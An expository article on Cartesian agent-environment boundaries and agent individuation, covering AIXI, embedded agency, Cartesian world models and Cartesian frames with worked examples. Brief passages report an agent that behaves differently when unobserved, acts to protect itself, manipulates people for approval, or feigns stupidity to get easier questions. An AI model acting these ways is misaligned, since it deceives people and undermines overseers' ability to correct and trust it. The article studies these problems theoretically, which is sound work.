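# Cartesian Boundaries and the Individuation of Agents in Multi-Agent Modelling

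## The agent, the environment and the line between them

A Cartesian boundary divides a modelled world into an agent and an environment that affect each other only through fixed channels, the agent's inputs and outputs. The name alludes to René Descartes, who took mind and body to be separate substances. Models in decision theory and in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards) normally assume such a division from the start. The modeller chooses where to draw it, and a system with many interacting parts can often be divided in more than one way. Individuation means deciding what counts as one agent, where it ends, and how many agents there are.

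In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that nothing that happens in a Cartesian universe can kill the agent or modify its processing. The universe can only send the agent sensory information in a set format. For example, a hot room can slow a person's thinking, but in a Cartesian universe it can only send the agent a temperature reading, without changing how fast the agent thinks.

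### What crosses the boundary

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) starts from an *interface*, a pair of finite sets with at least two members each. One set holds the possible *actions*, the symbols the agent can send. The other holds the possible *observations*, the symbols the environment can send back. For a passenger in a lift, the actions might be the buttons and the observations the floor numbers on the display. A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations exchanged so far (press 3, see 1, press 3, see 2). A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The environment is a similar rule that gives the probability of each observation after each history that ends in an action.

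This minimal notion of an agent includes no body, location or goal. Abel and colleagues identify the agent with the function from histories to action probabilities, so two devices with different internal workings are the same agent if they give the same action probabilities for every history. The finite sets are also an idealisation, as is the strict turn-taking, since a real passenger can hold down a button while reading the display.

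The definitions of agent and environment are also symmetrical. Abel and colleagues remark that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. After the swap, the lift is an agent whose actions are floor numbers and whose observations are button presses. Any reason for treating the passenger as the agent and the lift as the environment must therefore come from outside these definitions.

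There are three different things that one might want to predict here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them. Fix a list of button presses in advance and ask what the display will probably show: the rule that answers this for every possible list is the *environment channel*. Fix a list of displays and ask which buttons the passenger will probably press, and the corresponding rule is the *agent channel*. Finally, put the passenger in the lift and let the two run. The probability distribution over what then actually happens is the *joint process*. With $\pi$ for the policy, $e$ for the environment and $h_{t-1}$ for the history before turn $t$, the joint process is the product of the two sides' contributions, turn by turn:

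$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-1})\; e(o_t \mid h_{t-1}\, a_t)$$

One can always build the joint process from the two rules on the right, but one cannot always recover the rules from the joint process. Suppose that the passenger never presses 5. Then two lifts that differ only in what button 5 does have different environment channels but produce the same joint process with this passenger, so watching cannot tell them apart. The probability of an observation given an action is undefined when the action has probability zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which works with joint processes throughout and calls them "universes", addresses this problem by assuming a grain of uncertainty, meaning that the agent's predictive model must give every history some positive probability.

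A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict. The term covers both models of the environment channel and models of the joint process. These are different objects, so saying that two agents "have the same world model" means little unless we know what each one predicts.

### Two machines and two tapes

The usual formal setting is two computers that exchange symbols. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses two Turing machines (abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes), one for the agent's policy and one for the environment. Each machine's output tape is the other's input tape, so a machine can read only what the other has already written. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a perception, and the agent reads that perception.

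Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine can't access. The boundary between agent and environment depends mainly on this separation. Because the environment can't write to the agent's work tape, it can mislead the agent but can't directly alter its calculations.

Hutter notices the same symmetry between the two machines and breaks it by adding rewards. Every perception consists of an ordinary observation and a number, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum of these numbers. He rewards only the agent because humans will eventually be the environment it communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. He adds that the environment may also learn, but doesn't have to.

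If the agent knew the environment's program, choosing the best policy would be (in principle) mere calculation. The interesting case is an unknown environment, and here the clearest model is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first described in 2000. AIXI entertains every computable environment at once and trusts the simpler ones more. In cycle $k$ of a life that lasts $m$ cycles, it picks the action

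$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine that runs it. The last sum includes only the programs that return exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Each program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program three bits longer than another counts one eighth as much. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima look ahead to the end, averaging over what the environment might send and choosing the best action in reply at each step. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because a program drops out of the sum once the real history contradicts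 it. Hutter shows that the predictions of the remaining mixture converge on the true probabilities whenever the true environment is computable.

AIXI's world model thus covers only the environment channel. AIXI takes actions as inputs to $q$ and assigns them no probabilities. AIXI is also uncomputable, so its unlimited computing power is another idealisation besides the private work tape.

Hutter acknowledges that AIXI's behaviour also depends on the chosen sets of inputs and outputs, although he expects no bias if the sets are simple enough, "e.g. all strings of length $2^{16}$". He may well be right about how the signals are coded, but this leaves open which physical events they stand for. AIXI cannot work this out, because the theory assumes that someone has already decided where the tapes go.

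An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, distinguish embedded agents from those in the traditional framework, whose computation takes place outside the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) replaces the separate machines for agent and environment with one,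 an environment that is itself a computation and simulates the agent as it runs. All real agents are like Emmy, and the world can affect them through routes outside any specified interface, such as a drug or a blow to the head.

### More than one agent

With a single agent, one can draw the line somewhere sensible and call everything outside it "the environment". A second agent complicates this, because each agent is then part of the other's environment.

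Meulemans and colleagues extend the definitions to several agents that act simultaneously, each with its own actions, observations and policy. A shared multi-agent environment gives the probabilities of all the agents' next observations, given everything they have done and seen. Each agent's "personal environment" is derived from the shared one by inserting the policies of all the other agents and averaging over whatever that agent doesn't see. The result is an environment channel like any other. It still includes the other agents, but they no longer appear separately. If one of them had a different policy, the personal environment could be different too.

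Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that the standard model excludes environments populated by other intelligent agents. An agent can't infer how such neighbours will respond without some knowledge of their goals, and those goals may themselves take shape during the interaction. This seems too strong as a claim about the definitions, which allow an environment to respond to the whole history. An environment can therefore include a neighbour that learns or changes its mind, and the personal environment of Meulemans and colleagues accommodates one. The objection is stronger against AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable in a weak sense (a program can approximate their probabilities from below), but AIXI itself is not. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, and the guarantee that its predictions converge no longer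 applies. Weinbaum and Veitas also object, correctly, that the model takes the agent's contour for granted and leaves out the processes that form it.

Where the boundaries are drawn affects every agent's modelling problem. Suppose an engineer first counts a machine's battery as part of the environment and later counts it as part of the machine. Nothing physical changes, and another agent nearby will receive the same observations as before. But if that agent wants to know what would happen if the machine acted differently, it has to separate the machine's policy from the surrounding physics, and the engineer has moved the battery from one side of that separation to the other. The engineer could go further and decide that the machine is not a separate agent at all, in which case there is no second policy to model.

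There may be no single right place for the line. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and the choice of boundary can change important quantities such as the optimal policy. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where even the number of agents is unclear. Two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences. Depending on how one of them draws the boundary around itself, it might conclude that it controls both bodies or only one.

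### Two robots and a cart

A much simpler pair of robots raises these problems in a form we can calculate with. Two robots stand at a cart, and on each turn each robot either pushes or holds. The cart moves if and only if both push. One camera records whether the cart moves and shows both robots the same reading, "moved" or "not moved". Robot 1 pushes with probability 0.4 and robot 2 with probability 0.7, independently of each other and of earlier turns.

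In the vocabulary above, both robots have the same interface, with actions {push, hold} and observations {moved, not moved}. Their policies ignore the history. The example is tractable because it is heavily idealised. The wheels never stick, the camera never errs, and neither robot learns anything.

Each agent most obviously ends at the robot's casing, though the camera could just as well be a sense organ of robot 1, a sense organ shared by both robots, or part of the environment like the cart. There are presumably two agents, but somebody who bought the pair as a cart-moving machine might see a single agent with two arms. It is also unclear whether the robots' models can be matched. The robots get identical readings from the camera, but each one's environment consists of the cart, the camera and the other robot, so each has to model the other as part of its environment.

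"Matched" could mean two things here. A *translation* is a function that computes a variable or state of one agent's model from the other's, and it may work in only one direction. Suppose one weather station logs the temperature in degrees Celsius and another logs only "frost" or "no frost". A reader can derive the second log from the first but not the first from the second, because "frost" covers both −1 and −20.

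An *isomorphism* is a reversible mapping between two models that preserves their structure, including the rules for how states change. A mapping can be reversible without preserving those rules. For example, suppose two models both describe a traffic light that runs from green to amber to red and back to green, and a mapping between them sends green to green, amber to red and red to amber. The mapping can be undone without loss, but it puts the lights in the opposite order, so a correct prediction in one model becomes wrong when translated into the other.

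In the cart example, a model that tracks what both robots do can be translated into one that tracks only the camera's reading. The reverse translation fails when the camera reads "not moved", because that reading is not enough to determine which robots held.

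## What a fixed boundary leaves out

The two robots at the cart are model Cartesian agents. The cart can't run them over, the camera makes no errors, deciding takes no time or power, nothing in the world causes them to push or hold, and there are always two of them. All these assumptions are false of real robots. A modeller can fix most of the resulting problems by describing the world in more detail. The assumption that nothing causes an agent's actions is harder to drop, because without it the question of what the agent could have done instead may have no answer.

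### A computation the world can't reach

In a Cartesian model, the environment can't alter the agent's thinking. Yudkowsky gives two cases that break this assumption. A psychedelic mushroom changes how the eater thinks as well as what the eater sees, and an agent can drop an anvil on its own head. According to *Anvil Problem*, he also made the stronger claim that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, will sooner or later drop the anvil just to see what happens.

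AIXI's hypotheses are all about its environment. Its formula always derives later actions from the same maximisation over an intact memory, and no hypothesis covers a world in which that maximisation stops or goes wrong. AIXI can therefore represent an anvil falling on its hardware only as an event that might change what arrives on the input tape.

A fixed boundary lets the theorist treat the agent's policy as fixed. The theorist can then calculate an action's value assuming the agent will keep choosing well afterwards, without asking whether it will still be able to choose.

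Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, discusses the obvious patches in a dialogue between a defender of AIXI and a critic. The defender proposes a scanner that reads the machine's transistors and reports their states on the input tape. The critic replies that AIXI would learn to predict the reports but would still assume that its future actions follow from its present memories, whatever happens to the hardware. The defender then proposes training AIXI by punishing it a little more with each step it takes towards a cliff. But this teaches AIXI what its programmers think is dangerous, and AIXI might also notice that the punishments come only when somebody is near the button. A good reasoner would then want to find out what happens at the edge when nobody is watching. People can learn that a falling anvil would hurt them by seeing one hurt somebody else. AIXI can't apply that lesson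 to itself, because none of its hypotheses contains the whole of AIXI.

Any learner can die of a mistake before learning that it is one. A commenter in the discussion of Bensinger's dialogue said that only parental watchfulness had kept their children from maiming or killing themselves this way. Bensinger agreed that the important question is whether AIXI ever grows up. He wrote that his criticism is very wrong if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one.

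It may be enough for the agent to recognise interference. Suppose engineers tinker harmlessly with the machine's brain, so that it sometimes does something other than what it chose. A modified AIXI could ignore its record of past actions and recalculate, from its percepts alone, what it would have chosen at each step. If its percepts also show what its body did, it can spot the difference. If a computable rule corrupts this agent's actions, any sequence of percepts is provably exactly as likely as it would be for an uncorrupted AIXI in an environment that applies the same rule to the actions it receives. The tampering is then equivalent to a feature of the environment, which AIXI is good at learning. The agent could infer from small disturbances that an anvil would disturb it permanently. However, a real machine would only approximate the ideal choice, and might mistake its own past errors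 for tampering.

According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents that include their own vulnerability in their calculations will act to protect themselves as an unintended side effect.

### Thinking from outside, at no cost

A Cartesian agent is outside the environment it models, and its thinking uses none of that environment's resources. Demski and Garrabrant object that an agent can't contain a complete model of itself. If the agent is part of the environment, a complete model of the environment includes a complete model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent.

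More memory wouldn't remove the difficulty. In another of their examples, someone tries to map a road that is still being built, but the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Even a perfect cartographer couldn't draw an accurate map, because the route depends partly on the map.

Orseau and Ring also note that an embedded agent necessarily affects its environment whenever it computes anything, so calculating the consequences of its own actions involves self-reference. For example, if a computer has to forecast the temperature of the sealed room it stands in, running the forecast warms the room, and a more detailed forecast warms it more.

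With the agent safely outside, Bayesian reasoning comes with strong guarantees. Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis $h$ the starting weight $w_h$. The probability $\xi(x)$ that its whole mixture of hypotheses gives to any data $x$ is then at least $w_h\,h(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 h(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_h}.$$

The left side is the agent's total penalty for poor prediction, in bits, and the first term on the right is the penalty for $h$. If $h$ has a starting weight of 1/1024, the agent's total penalty never exceeds that of $h$ by more than 10 bits, however much data there is.

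Demski and Garrabrant point out that this bound holds even if none of the hypotheses is true. Most other desirable guarantees require a true hypothesis in the mixture. Without one, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be poor. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, also require a true hypothesis, which an agent smaller than its world generally won't have.

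Demski and Garrabrant worry that embedded agents face a different kind of problem, which a faster approximation to AIXI wouldn't solve. They don't object to AIXI just because it is too slow to run, since they accept theories that nobody could run if those theories explain something about agents that can be run. The warm room is a milder case, because the forecaster can add a term for its own heat, and a rough figure is enough.

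### Clean channels and fixed alphabets

The lift passenger sees exactly the floor number that the display sends, and the set of possible numbers never changes. For a robot, the first assumption fails as soon as its lens gets dirty, and the second as soon as somebody fits it with a microphone. Orseau and Ring observe that an agent whose code is stored in the environment can at least predict that people will give it new sensors, whereas AIXI can't, even in principle. A fixed alphabet does make histories comparable. They all use the same symbols, so the agent can look up what followed the last time it was in a similar position.

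A modeller can allow for new sensors by reserving symbols for them in advance, though this only works for sensors that somebody has foreseen. Noise is easier. Suppose the camera at the cart gives the wrong reading one time in ten, and robot 1 has just pushed. The cart has moved if robot 2 also pushed, which has probability 0.7. If the reading is "moved", the probability that the cart really moved is

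$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 0.95,$$

and if the reading is "not moved", there is still a chance of about 0.21 that it did. The calculation is routine, but it leaves a question about words. Is robot 1's observation the movement of the cart or the signal from the camera?

### A boundary that appears only from a distance

One answer treats the boundary as a feature of coarse descriptions, with no counterpart in the fine detail. For example, when two stars are far apart, the churning of the plasma in one has almost no effect on the other. To predict how they move, an astronomer needs only each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass. Given these summaries, the details of the two stars are approximately independent.

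The same idea gives an account of agents as abstractions. Divide a detailed description of the world into the system of interest, the things far away from it, and the noisy variables in between. Let $X$ be the detailed state of the system and $Y$ the detailed state of the faraway things. The noise wipes out most of the information that either carries about the other, leaving only what the summaries $f(X)$ and $g(Y)$ contain:

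$$P(Y \mid X) \approx P(Y \mid f(X)), \qquad P(X \mid Y) \approx P(X \mid g(Y)).$$

The agent's action is $f(X)$ and its observation is $g(Y)$. The modeller averages out the noisy variables, and the resulting coarse model looks like an agent and an environment exchanging symbols.

When a short program on a laptop multiplies 12 by 5, adds 3 and shows 63 on the screen, the user learns the number but nothing about the voltage in any particular transistor. Someone who opens the case and attaches a probe can read the voltages too, so the abstraction leaks. Whether something counts as "far away" therefore depends on the available instruments as well as on distance. Eating a mushroom can cause a leak in the other direction, because the mushroom's detailed chemistry affects the eater's brain by a route that the coarse model omits.

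On this account, an agent's input is a summary of the environment, not the raw data it receives. This distinction doesn't arise in the textbook model, where the symbol sent and the symbol received are the same. Here noise can make them differ, and the coarse model keeps only the summary. The raw data also depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Drawing a person's boundary at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve gives different raw data, but all three places carry much the same information about distant objects, so the summary hardly changes. In the cart example, robot 1's observation is whether the cart moved, and the camera's signal is a noisy message about that, so robot 1 can be uncertain of its own input, which would make no sense in the lift example.

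Outputs are less ambiguous because the coarse model includes the action as an object. The action is whatever the agent treats as under its control when it plans. This still leaves some freedom in where to draw the boundary, so a driver may reasonably count the car as part of herself.

This seems a good explanation of why the boundary is useful even though physics contains no such line. It is less helpful for finding agents, because the modeller has to choose the system and decide what counts as far away before looking for summaries. The two stars also pass the test as well as two people would, so something else has to distinguish an agent from any other well-separated lump of matter.

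### Agents that last

Cartesian agents do not split or merge. In the discussion of Bensinger's dialogue, a commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines that are in different places and share their data. AIXI could learn that when somebody destroys a machine, it can no longer see or act in that place. The commenter argued that AIXI could therefore handle the threat of destruction sensibly, because the loss shows up in its percepts while the rest of it keeps running. But the commenter deliberately left out the case in which somebody cuts the cables between the machines. The agent would then have to split into more than one, and it was no longer clear how it could learn to behave reasonably.

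Persistence matters because the formula adds up future rewards for a single recipient. After a split there are two recipients, and the formula has no rule for weighing one against the other. A merger leaves one agent with two histories, but a policy takes only one as input. A modeller who expects a split could start with two agents and treat them as perfectly coordinated while the cable holds. That corrects the description of what happens but doesn't settle how much the original agent should care about each successor.

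### Actions without causes

The usual model of choice is a function from actions to outcomes. The modeller compares the outcomes of "push" and "hold" and picks the action with the better one. This works because the action is a free variable, with no causes in the model. But an embedded agent's action is part of the environment and has causes like any other fact about it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that must take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about the money. If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it won't take the ten, the expected value of taking the ten is conditional on an event of probability zero, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero.

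An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse. Suppose it has a complete description of its own program and of the situation, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". If it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One such statement, $S$, is "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If $S$ had a proof, a long enough search would find it and the agent would take the five. The first half of $S$ would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$", it can also prove $S$. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.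 More time to think doesn't help, because the longer search produces the mistake.

A natural remedy is to make the agent act at random now and then, so that no action has probability zero. This often helps, but the results can mislead, because an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken for a reason. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed only as a rare random experiment may go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. An applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not get the job.

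None of this seems puzzling from outside, because we can see that the agent should take the $10 and can imagine replacing the agent with a better one. But in doing so, we have already divided the universe into an agent and what Demski and Garrabrant call "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent".

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine whether an agent can treat its actions as caused and still choose among them. They study a version of AIXI that explains its own actions with the same hypotheses it uses for its percepts. Hypotheses that predicted its latest action gain weight, so the agent treats its actions as evidence about its environment. They prove that in a very simple environment that echoes each action back as a reward of 0 or 1, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never becomes reliably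 confident that the echo will continue. The agent's probabilities can sum to less than one because the interaction might end. Rescaling them to sum to one fixes the problem for every deterministic environment.

The damaging sequences come from an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever produce one through its own choices. Even here, the agent's actions have causes only in its beliefs. They actually come from a maximisation outside all of its hypotheses, so it still has options to compare. An agent needs further machinery to predict itself accurately.

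### Preferences about the agent's own workings

The proposal of Cartesian world models keeps the boundary and describes more of what lies on the agent's side. As well as actions $A$ and observations $O$, there are states of the environment $E$ and internal states of the agent $I$. Four maps, which may involve chance, connect them:

$$\text{observe}: E \times A \to O, \quad \text{orient}: O \times I \to I, \quad \text{decide}: I \to A, \quad \text{execute}: E \times A \to E.$$

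An ordinary agent in this framework cares about the course of events, such as the number of paperclips in the environment. A *structural* agent cares about which decide map it has. It adopts the map $d$ that maximises $U(C, d)$, where $C$ is the rest of the model. For example, suppose a machine wants human approval. An ordinary version picks the action that will earn the most approval, which might be a moving speech about its own suffering. A structural version adopts the decision rule that people would rate most highly, and they would presumably rate an openly manipulative rule poorly.

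The framework's proponents concede several problems. If the agent discovers that the boundary isn't real and comes to think of itself as the whole universe, a preference about its decide map becomes a preference about the state of the world, and the safety advantage disappears. A rule's score also usually depends on which inputs come up, and those depend on how the agent responds. A question-answering machine might do well by seeming stupid, because people would then ask it easier questions. One usually can't tell from behaviour which sort of preference an agent has, so rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee the right sort. Finally, the calculation changes the decide map and holds everything else in $C$ fixed. If the world contains copies of the agent, their decisions would change too, and how to allow for this is an open problem.

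### Removing the boundary

Orseau and Ring remove the boundary in two steps. They first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, while a separate computer with unlimited power still runs the policy. At each time step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have, which may be quite different. Even with this partial embedding, no agent can eventually do as well as any other in every environment, because for each agent there is an environment that gives it no reward and gives all others the maximum.

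They then let the environment do the computing as well. Their definition of the best agent becomes

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_1$ is an initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits, $\rho$ is the best available estimate of how the world behaves, $u$ assigns a score to what has happened so far, and $\gamma_t$ sets how much the score at time $t$ counts. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. After the first step, $\pi_t$ only picks out the part of the world that receives the score.

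Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square patch of cells and scores a point for every step in which a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Other patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial patch is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn to dodge these patterns. The boundary between agent and environment can blur almost immediately, and the heart may move out of its original cells.

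The definition maximises only over the initial program, so whoever writes that program has options but the agent doesn't. Orseau and Ring accept this, remarking that only the processes that define the initial program, such as programmers, have genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. Demski and Garrabrant object that the approach relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The theory does allow questions that can't be posed in the Cartesian model, such as which part of the computation is the agent and what it would mean for that agent to die. But the interaction between agent and world is no longer explicit, and Orseau and Ring admit that this makes the agent's actions harder to reason about.

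In the discussion of *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, a commenter asked why a theory should have to deal with the absence of a boundary at all, since an engineer can always install a preprocessor that turns sensor data into a digital format, pass the result to a decision procedure and send its output to the motors. This is a fair point for someone building a machine, because the engineer supplies the boundary along with the hardware. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what a system that nobody designed could do. That person has to propose a set of options before comparing them, and Cartesian frames make the proposal explicit by setting out the agent's options and the environment's in a table.

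## Constructing a boundary with Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is one of the agent's options, each column is one way the rest of the world could be, and each entry is the possible world that results. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) starts with a set of possible worlds and no particular agent. Drawing a boundary then means arranging those worlds in a table. The same worlds can be arranged in many tables, so a modeller can compare different boundaries. The definition doesn't include inputs, outputs or time, which Garrabrant tries to recover from the pattern of entries.

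### Rows, columns and worlds

A frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds is a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and $\cdot$ is a function that takes one option from each set and returns a world. The world $a \cdot e$ results when the agent takes $a$ and the environment takes $e$. Mathematicians already knew these objects under the name Chu spaces.

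Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road has a view, but rain would make her late. The "worlds" here are just numbers for how much she likes the outcome:

$$\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{rain} & \text{cloud} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{seaside} & 1 & 5 & 7\\ \text{highway} & 5 & 5 & 5 \end{array}$$

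The *dual* of a frame, written $C^*$, swaps agent and environment by transposing the table. In the driver's dual, the weather is the agent and the choice of road is part of its environment. This is the same symmetry as between the lift and its passenger, and it gives every definition for agents a counterpart for environments.

### What an agent can control and observe

Garrabrant replaces outputs with the facts that an agent can force to be true or false. A fact is the subset $S$ of $W$ containing the worlds in which it holds. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it. It *controls* $S$ if it can do both. It then matters less whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says, because she can force facts about both.

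The replacement for inputs is less obvious. An agent can *observe* $S$ if, for any two of its options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it also has an option $a_2$ that amounts to "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and $a_1$ if it doesn't". In symbols, for every $e$ in $E$,

$$a_2 \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a_2 \cdot e \in S,\\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Consider somebody who will either carry an umbrella ($u$) or not ($n$), in rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). With only those two options, the agent can't observe the rain, because no row means "carry it if it rains, and otherwise don't". Adding two conditional options makes the rain observable:

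$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{rain} & \text{sun}\\ \hline \text{carry} & ur & us\\ \text{don't carry} & nr & ns\\ \text{carry only in rain} & ur & ns\\ \text{carry only in sun} & nr & us \end{array}$$

No agent can observe what it controls, provided that the environment has at least one option. Suppose a column contains a world inside $S$, which results from $a_1$, and a world outside $S$, which results from $a_0$. Consider the policy "do $a_0$ if $S$ holds, and $a_1$ if it doesn't". If the result in this column is inside $S$, it must match the result of $a_0$, which is outside. If it is outside $S$, it must match the result of $a_1$, which is inside. No option can implement this policy, so if $S$ is observable, every column lies wholly inside $S$ or wholly outside it. But an agent that controls $S$ has one row wholly inside $S$ and another wholly outside, so every column contains worlds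 both inside and outside $S$, and $S$ is not observable.

An agent with only one option can therefore "observe" everything, because "do $a$ if $S$ holds, and otherwise do $a$" is the same as $a$. An agent that can choose any world can observe only trivial facts. Garrabrant grants that this may seem counter-intuitive, since one might prefer to call the powerless agent blind, but replies that in a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on.

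He also adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row has the same entry there. The agent now controls nothing, because every row includes the meteor world. It can still ensure that it carries an umbrella if there is no meteor, and deleting the meteor column (an operation called *assuming*) restores its control over the umbrella. Unlike AIXI's hypotheses, the table can include a world in which the agent never exists.

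### Mapping one table onto another

Let $C = (A, E, \cdot)$ and $D = (B, F, \star)$ be two frames over the same worlds. A *morphism* from $C$ to $D$ is a pair of maps, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ back to $E$, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F.$$

The maps run in opposite directions, as if the first agent were playing the second agent's game through an interpreter. The agent picks $a$, and the interpreter turns it into $g(a)$, an option in the second table. The second environment responds with $f$, which the interpreter turns into $h(f)$, a column of the first table. The equation requires both tables to give the same world.

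Suppose the driver discovers a country road that she would rate 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from her old frame to the new one, which sends each old road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism in the other direction, because the old table doesn't contain a 6.

A morphism from $C$ to $D$ also implies that $D$'s agent can ensure everything $C$'s agent can. Every entry in row $g(a)$ of the second table equals some entry in row $a$ of the first, so if row $a$ lies inside $S$, row $g(a)$ does too.

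If $g$ and $h$ are both one-to-one and onto, the morphism is an *isomorphism*, and the tables differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns. An isomorphism here cannot rename the worlds, so it is stricter than one between two models of a traffic light, which can also rename the states.

Isomorphism is a little too strict for some purposes. If robot 1 can push silently or push while humming, and $W$ doesn't record the humming, the table has two identical rows for what is effectively one option. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call two frames *biextensionally equivalent* if they are isomorphic after duplicate rows and columns are deleted.

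### The robots' tables

Let $W$ record what both robots at the cart do on one turn, and write $PH$ for the world in which robot 1 pushes and robot 2 holds. The two robots' frames are

$$C_1:\ \begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{2 pushes} & \text{2 holds}\\ \hline \text{1 pushes} & PP & PH\\ \text{1 holds} & HP & HH \end{array} \qquad\qquad C_2:\ \begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{1 pushes} & \text{1 holds}\\ \hline \text{2 pushes} & PP & HP\\ \text{2 holds} & PH & HH \end{array}$$

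Each frame is the dual of the other. The robots have the same interface, so one might expect a morphism between their frames, but there is none. In a morphism from $C_1$ to $C_2$, both $a$ and $f$ would be actions of robot 1, and the equation would require these two worlds to be the same:

- robot 1 does $a$ and robot 2 does $h(f)$;
- robot 1 does $f$ and robot 2 does $g(a)$.

Let $a$ be "push" and $f$ be "hold". Robot 1 pushes in one of these worlds and holds in the other, so the worlds differ whatever $g$ and $h$ are. The same argument with the robots swapped shows that there is no morphism from $C_2$ to $C_1$. Another way to see this is that robot 1 can ensure that robot 1 pushes, and robot 2 can't.

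Now let $W$ record only whether the cart moved. The world $PP$ becomes "moved" and the other three become "not moved", so both robots have the table

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{other pushes} & \text{other holds}\\ \hline \text{push} & \text{moved} & \text{not moved}\\ \text{hold} & \text{not moved} & \text{not moved} \end{array}$$

Sending "push" to "push" and "hold" to "hold" on both sides gives an isomorphism. Finding only a morphism would prove much less. For example, sending everything to "hold" also satisfies the equation, because every entry it compares is "not moved".

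Garrabrant studies such changes of detail in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*. Merging worlds preserves every morphism and equivalence, so agents that match in a detailed world still match in a coarser one. The converse fails, as the cart example shows, because merging can also make frames equivalent that weren't before. The table below covers some other choices of $W$.

| What $W$ records | Morphisms between the robots' frames |
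|---|---|
| What each robot did | None in either direction |
| How many robots pushed | Isomorphic, with "push" sent to "push" |
| Whether the cart moved | Isomorphic, with "push" sent to "push" |
| Which robot pushed alone, if either did | Isomorphic, with "push" sent to "hold" |
| What robot 1 did | From robot 2's frame to robot 1's only |

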